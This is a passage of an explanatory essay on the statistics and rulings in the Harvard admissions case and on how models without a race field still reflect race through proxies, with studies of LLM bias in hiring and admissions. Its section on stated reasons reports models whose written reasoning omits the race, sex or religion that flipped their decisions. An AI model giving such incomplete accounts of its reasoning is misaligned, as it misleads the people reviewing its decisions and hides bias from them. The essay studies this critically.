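These numbers look small partly because Harvard rejected almost all applicants. Asian American applicants in Arcidiacono's sample had a 5.19% chance of admission. By his preferred estimate, their admission rate would have been about 19% higher if Harvard had treated them as white. With the personal rating included in the model, the increase would have been 10%. Even Card's estimate of −0.34 percentage points is roughly 6% of their chance of admission.

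The average also combines very different applicants. In Arcidiacono's model, being Asian American lowered the chance of admission by only 0.02 percentage points for the weaker half of Asian American applicants, who had almost no chance of getting in, but by 6.19 points for the strongest tenth. For a man who was not economically disadvantaged, the model estimated that being Asian American lowered z, the weighted sum in a logistic regression, by 0.466. If such an applicant had a 25% chance of admission, his z was ln(0.25/0.75), or about −1.10. Removing the penalty raises his z to −0.63 and his chance of admission to 34.7%. The estimated penalty was smaller for women.

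Adding the personal rating to Arcidiacono's model cut the estimated disadvantage by nearly half, and adding it to Card's removed most of it. The rating carried a racial gap into admissions, as in the invented example, but the comparison does not show whether Harvard's readers had created that gap.

Arcidiacono also found a penalty with the rating included, so his case did not rest entirely on the claim that the rating was biased. Before the lawsuit, Harvard's Office of Institutional Research had also found a significant penalty using models that included the rating, but these had far fewer controls than either expert's. Arcidiacono and colleagues also tested a combined version of Card's model on applicants outside the favored groups. The penalty became significant if they removed the personal rating, dropped parents' occupation or let the effect of disadvantage vary by race. Card's finding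 of no effect was sensitive to several choices, though Burroughs had reasons for accepting most of them.

### Why the trial judge ruled for Harvard

Burroughs treated the gap in personal ratings between white and Asian American applicants as real, and wrote that it "has not been fully and satisfactorily explained." But she thought Arcidiacono's model probably overstated the direct effect of race on the rating.

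The judge relied first on testimony. Harvard's admissions officers said they did not use race in the personal rating and had seen no improper discrimination, and she believed them. They made decisions together in committees where everyone could follow the discussion of each applicant, so any influence of race on the rating must have been subtle enough for many careful people to miss.

The missing variables and the letters also influenced her. She concluded that most of the gap probably came from what she called "race-affected inputs", such as recommendations and high school achievements, or from real differences in the qualities being rated. Applicants from different backgrounds may have different experiences to write about. Students with jobs may also get to know their teachers less well, and having a job may correlate with race. She expressly rejected the idea that Asian Americans are inherently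 less likable.

Burroughs thought biased Harvard readers were unlikely to have caused the gap in letter scores. She recognized that teachers and counselors might be biased, but held that Harvard was not responsible for the effects of their letters. Under this reasoning, an applicant could be rejected because of a teacher's or counselor's bias without Harvard having discriminated.

That left part of the gap that she could not measure. She said implicit bias might have slightly lowered Asian Americans' personal ratings, but she had no direct evidence of this. She also suggested that some readers might have subconsciously raised the personal ratings of African American and Hispanic applicants to match the race-conscious overall ratings they were giving. In Arcidiacono's model of the personal rating, the gap between Asian Americans and those two groups was considerably larger than the gap between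 Asian Americans and white applicants. But raising those two groups' ratings would not explain why white applicants also received higher ratings than Asian Americans.

Burroughs found that being Asian American had a slight effect on admission, whether or not the model included the personal rating, and that this effect did not demonstrate an intent to discriminate. She thought the effect might even turn positive if a model could capture more of what was in the files. SFFA had not presented a single Asian American applicant whom Harvard had overtly discriminated against, or who was better qualified than an admitted white applicant on everything Harvard valued. Comments in office emails and in the 480 application files the parties had selected for analysis did not persuade her of any pervasive bias.

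She wrote that the statistics perhaps tell "what" but "do not tell 'why,'" and a claim of intentional discrimination depends on why. This reasoning puts applicants in a difficult position, because the more subjective a rating is, the easier it is to attribute a gap to something the model left out. Subjective ratings are hard to model because they draw on essays and impressions that no database contains.

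Burroughs did not consider the process perfect. She recommended training on implicit bias, clear rules on the use of race, and telling admissions officers about any significant racial disparities in the ratings. But she warned against using statistics to make the distribution of ratings exactly equal among groups, which might amount to a quota.

### What the appeals court reviewed

SFFA's appeal focused on the personal rating, arguing that Burroughs should not have relied on any model that included it. The First Circuit rejected this argument, but it did not decide the statistical question afresh, because an appeals court overturns a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. Choosing between two plausible readings of the evidence is not clear error.

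The First Circuit distinguished between race correlating with the rating and race influencing it. Including the rating in a model of admissions decisions can hide discrimination if race influences the rating, but if the two are only correlated, leaving it out can make a college appear to discriminate when it doesn't. The court held that Burroughs could reasonably find correlation without influence, given the officers' testimony, the poor fit of Arcidiacono's rating model and the evidence about essays and letters. On that finding, leaving the rating out would cause omitted-variable bias, so she could use the model that included it.

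The court added that letters could differ by race even if teachers were not prejudiced. One brief cited research that Asian American students more often attend public high schools, where counselors with too many students may write perfunctory letters. Under this explanation, the letters differ because of how well the recommender knows the student, which would affect any student at such a school.

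The First Circuit also discounted the effect of −0.34 points found when the personal rating is left out. It called the model that produced this figure SFFA's "preferred model," although the model was a version of Card's and SFFA's expert had estimated a penalty three times as large. The court noted that the effect was statistically significant in only one of the six years, for the class of 2018, and slightly positive in two others.

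That argument is weaker than it looks because a single year has about a sixth of the data, which makes its estimate roughly √6, or 2.4, times less precise than an average over all six. A small, steady penalty could exist without being statistically significant in most individual years. The two positive years are better evidence for Harvard, but one of them was the class of 2019, which Harvard chose after SFFA had sued. Burroughs suggested that any implicit bias might have faded once the admissions office faced the allegations.

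The First Circuit assumed, as SFFA wanted, that Harvard had to disprove intentional discrimination. It said such discrimination includes "stereotyped thinking or other forms of less conscious bias" as well as open hostility. That makes the officers' testimony less conclusive, because people can sincerely deny a bias they don't know they have. The court responded that Burroughs had called implicit bias only possible, not likely, and that without direct evidence, that possibility did not undermine her finding.

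### The economists' continuing dispute

The two groups of economists still disagree about what justifies leaving a variable out. Akerlof and colleagues hold that researchers should decide this before looking at the results and exclude a relevant factor only for a compelling reason, because otherwise they can too easily keep dropping variables until they get the answer they want. Akerlof's group thinks Harvard's acknowledged use of race justified excluding the overall rating, while the officers' testimony was a reason to keep the personal rating.

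Their rule guards against a real danger, but here it gives great weight to the defendant's own account. Arcidiacono and colleagues warn that the rule offers institutions a "blueprint" for discrimination. An employer could invent a likability score, mark down one group on it and then insist that every analysis control for likability.

They also argue that omitted factors are unlikely to explain the penalty in admissions. Asian Americans were stronger than white applicants on the measured factors that predict admission, with 13.1% of them in the top tenth against 10.5% of white applicants. Economists often assume that a group stronger on measured factors is also stronger on unmeasured ones. Their preferred model also predicted decisions well. They calculate that it would correctly identify about 64% of admitted applicants, although Harvard admitted only about one applicant in eighteen.

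This argument is stronger for admission than for the personal rating. The model of the rating fit the data much less well, so unmeasured differences could matter more. High scores for academics and activities are also limited evidence of how warmly a teacher writes about an applicant's character.

Harvard's alumni interviewers, who met the applicants, also gave a personal rating, and the Asian American penalty in their ratings was much smaller. UNC rated applicants' personal qualities too, and Arcidiacono, using a similar model, found no difference there between Asian American and white applicants. If differences in character or teachers' letters explained Harvard's gap, we would expect some sign of them at UNC. These comparisons are imperfect, because UNC had different applicants, readers and criteria, and an interview provides different information from a file. Still, both results make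 it less likely that the applicants' own qualities explain the whole gap, though they don't show how much of it came from Harvard's readers.

A more direct test would change an applicant's race and nothing else. Researchers studying discrimination in other settings do this by sending matched fictitious applications. Arcidiacono and colleagues consider that impractical for American colleges, since each invented student would need essays, letters from teachers and a counselor, and often an interview. An auditor testing a scoring model can change one part of a file and have the model score it again.

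## How does a model that is never shown race come to reflect it?

Deleting the race field from a model's data leaves in place the past decisions that the model learns from and the other features, some of which correlate with race. Race can still affect the scores if those decisions were racially biased, if a single feature carries much of the information that the race field held, or if several features together reveal race although none does so alone. These causes often combine, because a model trained on biased decisions can use features that reveal race to reproduce the bias.

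### Biased labels

If past raters marked one group down, the weights that best match their ratings will lower that group's scores too. The fitting process does not separate the effect of an applicant's merits on a rating from the effect of the rater's prejudice. More data only lets the model estimate the raters' habits more precisely. An accuracy test won't expose the problem if it compares the model's predictions with other ratings by the same people.

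In a well-known example recounted by Leininger, Veit and colleagues in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Amazon trained a résumé screener, since discontinued, on hiring records from a period when the company recruited mostly men. The system learned to penalize terms and experiences that were more common among women.

Harvard's personal ratings would be harder to interpret as training labels, because the trial never fully established why Asian Americans scored lower on them. A model trained to predict those ratings would reproduce whatever part of the gap its inputs could predict, whether it came from Harvard's readers, teachers' letters or real differences between applicants.

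Language models also learn from human ratings. Developers often train them with a reward model, a scoring model fitted to people's judgments of which answers are better. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored texts in African American English lower and were 4% less accurate on them on average.

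A model's scores can differ by race even if the raters who labelled its training data were unbiased. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that if the outcome itself differs between groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference.

### How one feature takes over the missing weight

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size and merit, and past raters judged merit correctly but then took one point off every member of group A. A model trained on those scores, with a field for group, would give membership in A a weight of −1 and reproduce the whole one-point gap.

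The developer now deletes that field. One yes-or-no feature remains, such as membership in a certain club. It has nothing to do with merit, but 80% of group A and 20% of group B belong. With 100 people in each group, the past ratings look like this:

| | People from A | People from B | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club members | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Everyone else | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |

Least squares, the usual method for fitting numerical labels, here predicts the average past rating of people with the same answer on club membership. It takes 0.8 points off every member and 0.2 off everyone else, so membership gets a weight of −0.6. People in group A lose an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points, and people in group B lose 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The model keeps a gap of 0.36 points between the groups, even though it has no record of who belongs to which.

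It also redistributes the penalty. The 20 club members from group B lose 0.8 points each, although the raters didn't penalize them, while the 20 people in group A who never joined lose only 0.2 each.

For the general rule, let p be the share of group A that has the feature and q the share of group B. Group A supplies p/(p + q) of the people with the feature and (1 − p)/(2 − p − q) of the people without it. The difference between these two fractions is the size of the penalty that the model attaches to the feature:

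penalty = (p − q) / [(p + q)(2 − p − q)].

The feature is more common in group A by p − q, so the groups' average scores differ by the penalty times p − q:

gap = (p − q)² / [(p + q)(2 − p − q)].

When the two shares add up to 100%, the denominator is 1 and the gap is the square of the difference in shares. For 80% and 20%, that is 0.6², or 0.36. For 95% and 5%, it is 0.9², so 0.81 of the original point remains. With other shares, the gap is larger than the square. For example, a feature found in 60% of one group and 10% of the other gives a gap of 0.27, while the square is 0.25. The gap always equals the squared correlation between the feature and group membership.

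The difference in shares determines both how large a penalty the model learns and how much more often that penalty falls on group A.

### Many weak clues

Squaring makes a weak proxy look harmless. A feature that 60% of group A and 40% of group B have keeps only 0.04 of a point. But suppose a model has k such features, each of which would keep a gap of g by itself, and they are related to one another only because they are all related to the group. A weighted sum of them keeps

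gap = kg / [1 + (k − 1)g].

| Number of features | Gap if each has shares of 80% and 20% | Gap if each has shares of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

This is why deleting a suspicious feature often achieves little. When the model has two of the stronger features, it gives each a weight of −0.44. If the developer deletes one and refits the model, the other's weight changes to −0.60 and a gap of 0.36 remains. When the model has ten, deleting one lowers the gap only from 0.85 to 0.84, because the other nine take over most of its weight.

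Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how clues add up in résumés without names. They generated 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two sexes. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash guess each applicant's sex and graded its guesses by F1, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every guess is right. The score was 0.474 when the résumés listed only languages, no better than with no clues. It rose to 0.774 with activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

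The model could identify ethnicity from the languages alone almost every time, without combining several clues. Human volunteers did about as well as the model once they saw all the clues. But the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical clues, such as building custom PCs for men and baking for women, so ordinary résumés will usually reveal less.

Two features can each carry no information about a trait but identify it completely when combined. Imagine a file of people in Lisbon and Boston. In Lisbon the natives speak Portuguese at home and the immigrants speak English, while in Boston it is the other way round. If all four groups are the same size, neither city nor language alone helps predict who is an immigrant, but the two together identify every immigrant. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives a similar example and notes that the type of model matters. A weighted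 sum of city and language cannot express this pattern, but a more flexible model can find it without anyone specifying it.

Developers also have trouble knowing which inputs to delete. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, programmers have no agreed definition of a racial proxy and tend to rely on intuition. Online purchases, location data or membership in a digital group may track race more closely than the zip codes and incomes people usually suspect.

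Leininger and colleagues combined each of 30 anonymized profiles of real German job seekers with 40 German and Turkish names, and had language models write a résumé for every combination. They then removed the names and contact details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A logistic regression on the remaining words could still distinguish résumés written for men's names from those written for women's. Given one of each, it identified which was which about 90% of the time for résumés written by ChatGPT and 91.5% of the time for those written by Gemini.

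The most revealing word was "Fachkraft", a formally neutral German term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. A list of forbidden features probably wouldn't include it. The same method could barely detect whether a name had been German or Turkish, so a text that reveals one protected trait may not reveal another. These differences came from the language models, which were given the names when writing, so the experiment doesn't show how much a résumé written by its owner would reveal.

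### Capacity and use

Leininger and colleagues warn that the ability to recover a trait is not evidence of discriminatory hiring. Tschantz likewise distinguishes proxy capacity, which is how well a feature or set of features predicts the protected trait, from proxy use, which is what a particular model does with the feature. Tschantz's simplest test for proxy use is whether changing the feature changes the model's output. This subject requires a stricter version, which measures how far the decision depends on the part of the feature that predicts the trait.

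A model may be able to infer race from its inputs without using it. Suppose the raters in the club example had been fair and had taken nothing off group A's ratings. Club membership would predict the group as well as before, but it would no longer help predict the ratings, so the model would give it zero weight. Similarly, Weerts and colleagues note that an algorithm could probably work out skin color from the photographs in a face recognition data set, but that doesn't mean every system built on those photographs uses skin color to anyone's disadvantage.

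A model can also rely on a feature that does not predict the trait by itself. In Lisbon and Boston, home language alone does not predict who is an immigrant, but a model that marks down immigrants would rely on it together with the city. Testing each feature separately for correlation with the trait would flag neither. A model may also rely heavily on a feature without any proxy use in the stricter sense, if that feature has no connection with the trait, alone or in combination with others.

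A feature's capacity to act as a proxy also depends on who is in the data. Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates with a trait in the United States as a whole, does not in Georgia, and does strongly in Atlanta. Whether it counts as a proxy depends on where an employer uses the model. Since most features correlate at least weakly with race in some population, an auditor who looked only for capacity could flag almost any feature as a proxy.

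Even in a weighted sum, where each variable's weight is visible, the weight can be a misleading measure of how much the variable affects the score. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's college major but a large weight to years of programming experience. Students who major in software engineering start programming earlier, so their major affects the score through their years of experience. Changing only the major in an applicant's file would not reveal this effect.

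### Features with a reason of their own

A feature can have high capacity and high use and still be a poor example of a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the hemoglobin variant that causes sickle cell anemia. The variant is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result correlates with race. A model that predicts the disease will rely on the test almost entirely, but it does so because the variant causes the disease. It would rely on the test just as much if the variant were equally common in every racial group.

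Fagan (2025) gives an invented example of the opposite case in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*. A bank is not allowed to refuse loans because of marital status, but its model predicts defaults from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they have. These two features explain all the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, their predictive power falls to zero, because they had predicted defaults only by revealing who was divorced.

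Leaving race out of a model distorts the estimated effects of the features correlated with it. One test for this omitted-variable bias is to add race and check whether the other weights change. At the Harvard trial, the dispute over omitted variables was about missing essays.

Real features often reflect both merit and group. In the club example, if members have learned something useful there, worth 0.3 points of merit, the raters credit this correctly and then take one point off group A as before. A model with a field for group would give membership a weight of +0.3 and group A a weight of −1. Without the field, membership gets 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The model penalizes a real merit because members probably belong to the group that the raters disliked. Group A scores 0.18 points lower than group B on average, though on merit it should score 0.18 points higher. Deleting membership from the model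 would remove the penalty but also the credit that members had earned.

The test cannot identify the proxy when a trait and a feature predict the outcome equally well. Tschantz points out that some fitting methods then split the weight between the two, while others assign it almost arbitrarily. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which is standing in for the other without knowing how the outcome comes about.

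Knowing the causes also makes it possible to distinguish cases that look alike statistically. Weerts and colleagues describe an insurer that lacks a direct measure of careful driving. If women drive more safely and more often work part time, the insurer's model may favor part-time workers, but part-time work helps the prediction only because it indicates sex. They contrast this with a hiring model that uses the vocabulary in an application letter to predict qualifications. If education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less likely to be religious, the model would put religious applicants at a disadvantage, but vocabulary would be useful because of its link with education, not religion.

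### What language models do with the clues

A language model that ranks applicants has no list of weights that an outsider can read, so researchers test whether it uses race by changing a detail in an application and comparing the results. Tan and colleagues had 18 models score résumés from 1 to 100, then counted how often each group got the top score for a job. On average across the models, the rates for the best and worst groups differed by 6.3 percentage points. Chinese men did best most consistently, and Malay women had the lowest average rank.

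Some of the clues may have been relevant to the job, since membership in a robotics club could suggest technical skill. But the ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In a separate test with four models, the résumés differed only in the languages listed, and no job required a particular language. Every model selected the version associated with Chinese applicants most often.

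*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the strongest evidence of proxy use. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymized résumés, listing the applicant as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The prompts described the company and told the models not to discriminate, but the models still favored applicants linked to the historically Black colleges. In this test and a related one that used names, the differences in interview rates reached 7.6 percentage points.

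The colleges differ in prestige and much else besides race, so the line's effect could have had other causes. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of texts to find how the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, differ for Black and white people. They neutralized that difference while the models processed the résumés, and most of the preference for the historically Black colleges disappeared. A correction for race should not have had that effect if the preference came from prestige or location.

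The models in that experiment favored Black applicants, but Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. They gave 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, offered white-sounding names an interview 2.12 percentage points more often. Among the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favored Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but they compared finished models and so could not isolate the effect of training.

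Names are the most obvious clue to race, but correcting for them does not correct for other clues, such as dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested names and dialect on 19 models. All 19 were more likely to judge a person hireable if the text used a Black-sounding name, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But when the same self-introduction appeared in African American English instead of Standard American English, all 19 were less likely to judge the writer hireable, by 30.5 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. An audit that changed only names would have found a small advantage for Black applicants and missed the much larger penalty for African American English.

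The names experiment also produced a pattern like the one in Harvard's ratings. Most of the models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident, sociable and warm than people with white names. The differences averaged 2.5 to 4.3 points, and few were statistically significant in any single model.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that language models judged speakers of African American English less favorably because of their dialect, yet described African Americans more favorably when race was mentioned explicitly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ranking may make the problem worse. Models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair expressed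 the same intent in African American English and in Standard American English. The ratings within a pair differed more when the two tweets appeared in the same prompt than when they appeared separately, although some versions of Meta's Llama model did not consistently show this pattern. An employer who tests a model on single applications and then uses it to compare candidates could therefore underestimate its bias.

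Dialect may signal social standing as well as race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models attached more negative adjectives to speakers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin when the subject was housing. The models showed no such consistent penalty for Nigerian Standard English, although its speakers share the nationality and race of people who speak Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English has more prestige within Nigeria, so the models seem to respond partly to a dialect's status. A penalty on low-status English will still fall heavily on Black applicants, but removing what a model infers about race might not eliminate that penalty.

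### When the stated reasons leave the trait out

Many language models can write out their reasoning before giving a decision, but a reviewer who reads it can still miss proxy use. Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it offered Black and female applicants interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They found no acknowledgment of race or sex in the model's written reasoning for any of the 63 résumés where changing only the applicant's apparent race or sex flipped the decision.

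In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for unstated influences on models' decisions in hiring, lending and university admissions. Their software proposed details that might affect the decisions, produced two versions of each file and compared the decisions of seven models. It reported a detail as an unstated influence if it significantly changed the decisions but the models cited it in their written reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

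The admissions test used 1,500 invented applications with academic records and personal statements. In four of the seven models, a white-sounding name lowered the chance of admission by 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points, and the name or the applicant's race seldom appeared as a factor in the reasoning. A college that relied on one of these models could give some applicants a racial preference that nobody had chosen and that did not appear in its records.

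In one example of how this can happen, Arcuschin and colleagues changed only the sentence about the applicant's religion in a loan application. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, but approved the other because good credit supposedly outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

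Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning was more explicit. It often guessed an applicant's race from the name, and in some admissions cases it counted that race as an advantage because the applicant would add diversity. In lending cases, it noted the same kind of information but called it irrelevant. Such remarks show that the model has inferred the trait, but only comparing decisions can show whether the inference affected the result.

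## How does a model's rating differ from a human reader's judgement?

Some colleges now use software for part of the application reading that Harvard's admissions officers did themselves. Those that discuss it publicly say a person still decides, so a model usually assists or checks a human reader. The differences between a model's rating and a reader's judgement matter because Harvard's trial depended on what its officers intended and whether a judge believed them.

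### What admissions offices use software for

At Virginia Tech, two people used to score each of an applicant's four short essays on a 12-point scale. In the fall of 2025, a language model trained on past essays and the scoring rubric replaced one of them. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the model only confirms the human score. If the two scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay, and admissions staff make every final decision. The university had received a record 57,622 applications the year before. Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that the model can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour. The university expects to save at least 8,000 hours of reading.

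The two-point rule can miss a bias that affects both the model's score and the reader's. Suppose an essay deserves a 9, but the reader gives it a 7 because of a prejudice that was common among past readers. A model trained on those readers' scores will probably give it about a 7 too, so no one else reviews the essay. Under the old system, the second reader might have given it a 9. Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for fairness.

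Other colleges use software for narrower tasks. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Harvard's co-defendant in the Supreme Court, says AI programs give its readers "data points" about essays and transcripts. Its student newspaper had reported that the software assessed grammar and writing style, which drew many complaints. At the California Institute of Technology, applicants who submit research projects answer a chatbot's questions about them on video, and faculty review the recording. Stony Brook University has tested summaries of essays and recommendation letters that point out circumstances such as a parent's death. Gecker also describes a Georgia Tech tool that only reads transfer students' transcripts. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) attributes the trend partly to funding pressures.

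Nobody has a reliable count of these uses. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys that suggest about half of admissions offices were using some kind of AI tool by 2023. In September 2026 the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits for Congress, how widespread the practice is and how colleges ensure the software treats applicants impartially. His letter mentions reports that some colleges use AI for final decisions or are considering it.

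### Models that score character

*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest published equivalent of an automated personal rating. Co-author Louis Hickman also leads the team behind Virginia Tech's essay reader. The study used 309,594 applications from 2008 and 2009, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Research assistants and 36 admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays and marked which of seven qualities each showed, including leadership, perseverance and prosocial purpose (wanting to help others). The researchers then trained a separate language model for each quality and each type of rater, and used the models to rate the remaining essays.

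| | Research assistants' ratings | Admissions officers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two people | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Correlation between model and people | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Average difference between demographic groups in the model's scores | 0.05 standard deviations | 0.06 standard deviations |

The models agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. This can happen when readers share a standard but each adds some quirks. Suppose each reader's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the standard. If their quirks are unrelated, two readers' ratings will have a correlation of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other, while the ratings of a model that captured the standard exactly would have a correlation of 0.6 with each reader's. Training on many readers averages out their individual quirks, but not a prejudice that most of them hold, because that prejudice is part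 of the standard they share.

The differences between groups were small, especially compared with the average gap of 0.38 standard deviations on standardized tests. The main exception was prosocial purpose, where women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men, and the human ratings had a similar gap.

These results support the way Lira and colleagues collected their labels more than machine scoring in general. Their raters looked for one defined quality at a time in a short essay from a de-identified application. Harvard's readers gave a single mark for character after seeing the whole file, usually including race. A model trained on Harvard's ratings would have learned from very different labels. Earlier research that Lira and colleagues cite found that the content and style of application essays correlated more strongly with household income than SAT scores did. Essays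 reveal a lot about a writer's background, and how much of that affects the score depends on what the developer trains the model to predict.

Agreement with human raters also doesn't show that a model's ratings are useful. Lira and colleagues checked whether the scores predicted who would graduate within six years, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The seven scores together reached 0.56 or 0.58, depending on whose ratings the models were trained on.

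Since then, applicants have gained AI writing tools. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) describes classifiers that predict an applicant's background from an essay. Depending on the model, they classified 74% to 90% of AI-written essays as the work of students with college-educated parents, and 60% to 95% as the work of private school students, although 85% of the real applicants had attended public schools. Using such a tool may therefore hide an applicant's background and earn the essay any credit a scoring model gives to a privileged style.

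Colleges can also prompt a general language model to score essays without training it on their own ratings. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, guess whether students were native speakers of English. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. For some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. Identifying them might have biased its scores against them, but essays that are easy to identify may also contain more of the language mistakes that make scoring difficult.

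A prompted model can be biased in different ways from a human reader. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models giving college advice rated African American girls 0.37 points higher than "a student" when the description contained little else. Research has found that human educators tend to underestimate African American students. The models also rated Asian students higher, which matches a human stereotype. A college that checked a model only for the prejudices it knew from its own staff could miss the higher ratings for African American girls.

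### Models that predict the admissions decision

Other models use the admission decision as the training label. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin built GRADE, which applied logistic regression to past admission records to estimate each new applicant's chance of entering its graduate program. GRADE did not make final decisions, but *Proactive and reactive engagement of artificial intelligence methods for education* notes that it reduced the number of full reviews and the time experts spent on each application. A score can affect an applicant this way even if it isn't a cut-off.

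In 2022, Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university to test whether such scores influence admissions officers. They trained one model on a single year of past decisions and another on that year and the year before. The models were about equally accurate and used the same features, which at that time still included race. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant.

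The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. When the scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee, Alvero and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which model's score they saw.

The experiment is good evidence against blind obedience to a score, but it doesn't rule out a meaningful effect. The standard error was 0.33 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 1.1 points in the chance of admission. Only about 4.2% of these applicants got in, so an increase of that size would be about a quarter of their chance. The experiment also compared scores from two models and had no group without a score. If both models had learned the same bias from past decisions, they would have given the same applicants lower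 scores, and random assignment between them could not have revealed any effect of that bias.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues review research from other fields in which human control did not consistently correct a model's bias. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers who could override a risk score reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% to 9%. But in Kentucky, judges who could override a recommended bail decision did so more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

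In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues simulated removing race from models that rank applicants for review. Removing race made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit, and made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, used data on a national sample of teenagers to predict who would do badly in college, meaning a grade average below 2.75. They then simulated admissions with three models and compared classes in which the same share of students, 14%, would fall below that mark. Black students made up 7% of the class admitted with a race-blind model, 11% with a model whose inputs the researchers had adjusted so that Black and white students had the same averages, and 19% with a model that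 used race as a feature. The race-blind model ranked some applicants among the most likely to struggle, while the race-aware model more accurately placed them in the tenth least likely to. The same high school record can predict different college results in different groups, but a race-blind model applies one pattern to everyone. A college could not now use the race-aware model to choose students.

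### Whose purpose counts?

Disparate treatment requires intent, and a model has none, so one has to look for intent in the people around it. Weerts and colleagues note that most American scholars have therefore assumed that a developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving the protected trait out of the features, unless someone deliberately chose other features to harm a group.

The designer is the most obvious person whose intent could lie behind a model's rating. A developer who adds neighborhood to a model to keep down the number of Asian Americans admitted has the same purpose as a reader who lowers their ratings for that reason. With a language model, whoever writes the prompt is also a designer. An admissions officer who instructs it to favor applicants likely to make the class more diverse has given it a criterion, and the wording is evidence of what the officer wanted.

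A college that buys a finished model may know nothing about how the seller chose the model's features. If the seller had a discriminatory purpose, the college doesn't share it merely by buying the model. But the college may have a discriminatory purpose of its own, for instance if it asked for scores that would reproduce last year's racial mix.

The hardest case is a college that keeps using its model after an audit shows that it disadvantages a group. The Supreme Court gave the usual test for discriminatory purpose in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), which upheld a hiring preference for veterans although nearly all of them were men. Under that test, the decision-maker must have chosen or reaffirmed a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. "Reaffirmed" covers someone who inherits a model and renews it. But a college that renews the model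 because it saves 8,000 hours of reading is acting in spite of the disparity, and knowing about the disparity does not by itself prove intent. The inference of intent would be stronger if the college had turned down an equally accurate and equally cheap model with a smaller disparity and could not explain why.

Harvard is a partial parallel, because its analysts had found a penalty for Asian Americans before the lawsuit and the college kept using the personal rating. Judge Burroughs still did not find intent to discriminate. But those early regressions were rough, and an audit that isolated the effect of race in a model would be harder to explain away. If knowing the result of an audit increases a college's legal risk, the college also has a reason not to commission one.

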